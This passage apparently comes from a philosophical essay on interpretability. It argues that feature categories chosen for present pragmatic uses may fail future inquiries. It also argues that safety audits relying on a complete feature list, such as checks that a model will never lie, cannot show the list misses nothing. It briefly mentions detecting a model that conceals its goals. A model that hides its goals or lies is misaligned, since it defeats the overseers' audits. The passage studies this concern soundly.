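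They would also lose a reason to expect units to stay useful. Franklin-Hall points out that classifications take a lot of work and that our interests will almost certainly change, so we should want categories that suit future inquirers as well as ourselves. A unit that researchers chose because it helps steer today's chatbots may not help them find out whether a later model conceals its goals. Units that served several unrelated purposes would be more likely to stay useful. A strict pragmatist could agree, but only by counting future purposes among the present ones.

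Safety checks that depend on having a complete list of a model's features would lose the most. One example is going through the list to confirm that the model will never lie. Each unit on the list may be excellent for prediction and control, but that doesn't show that the list leaves out nothing important.
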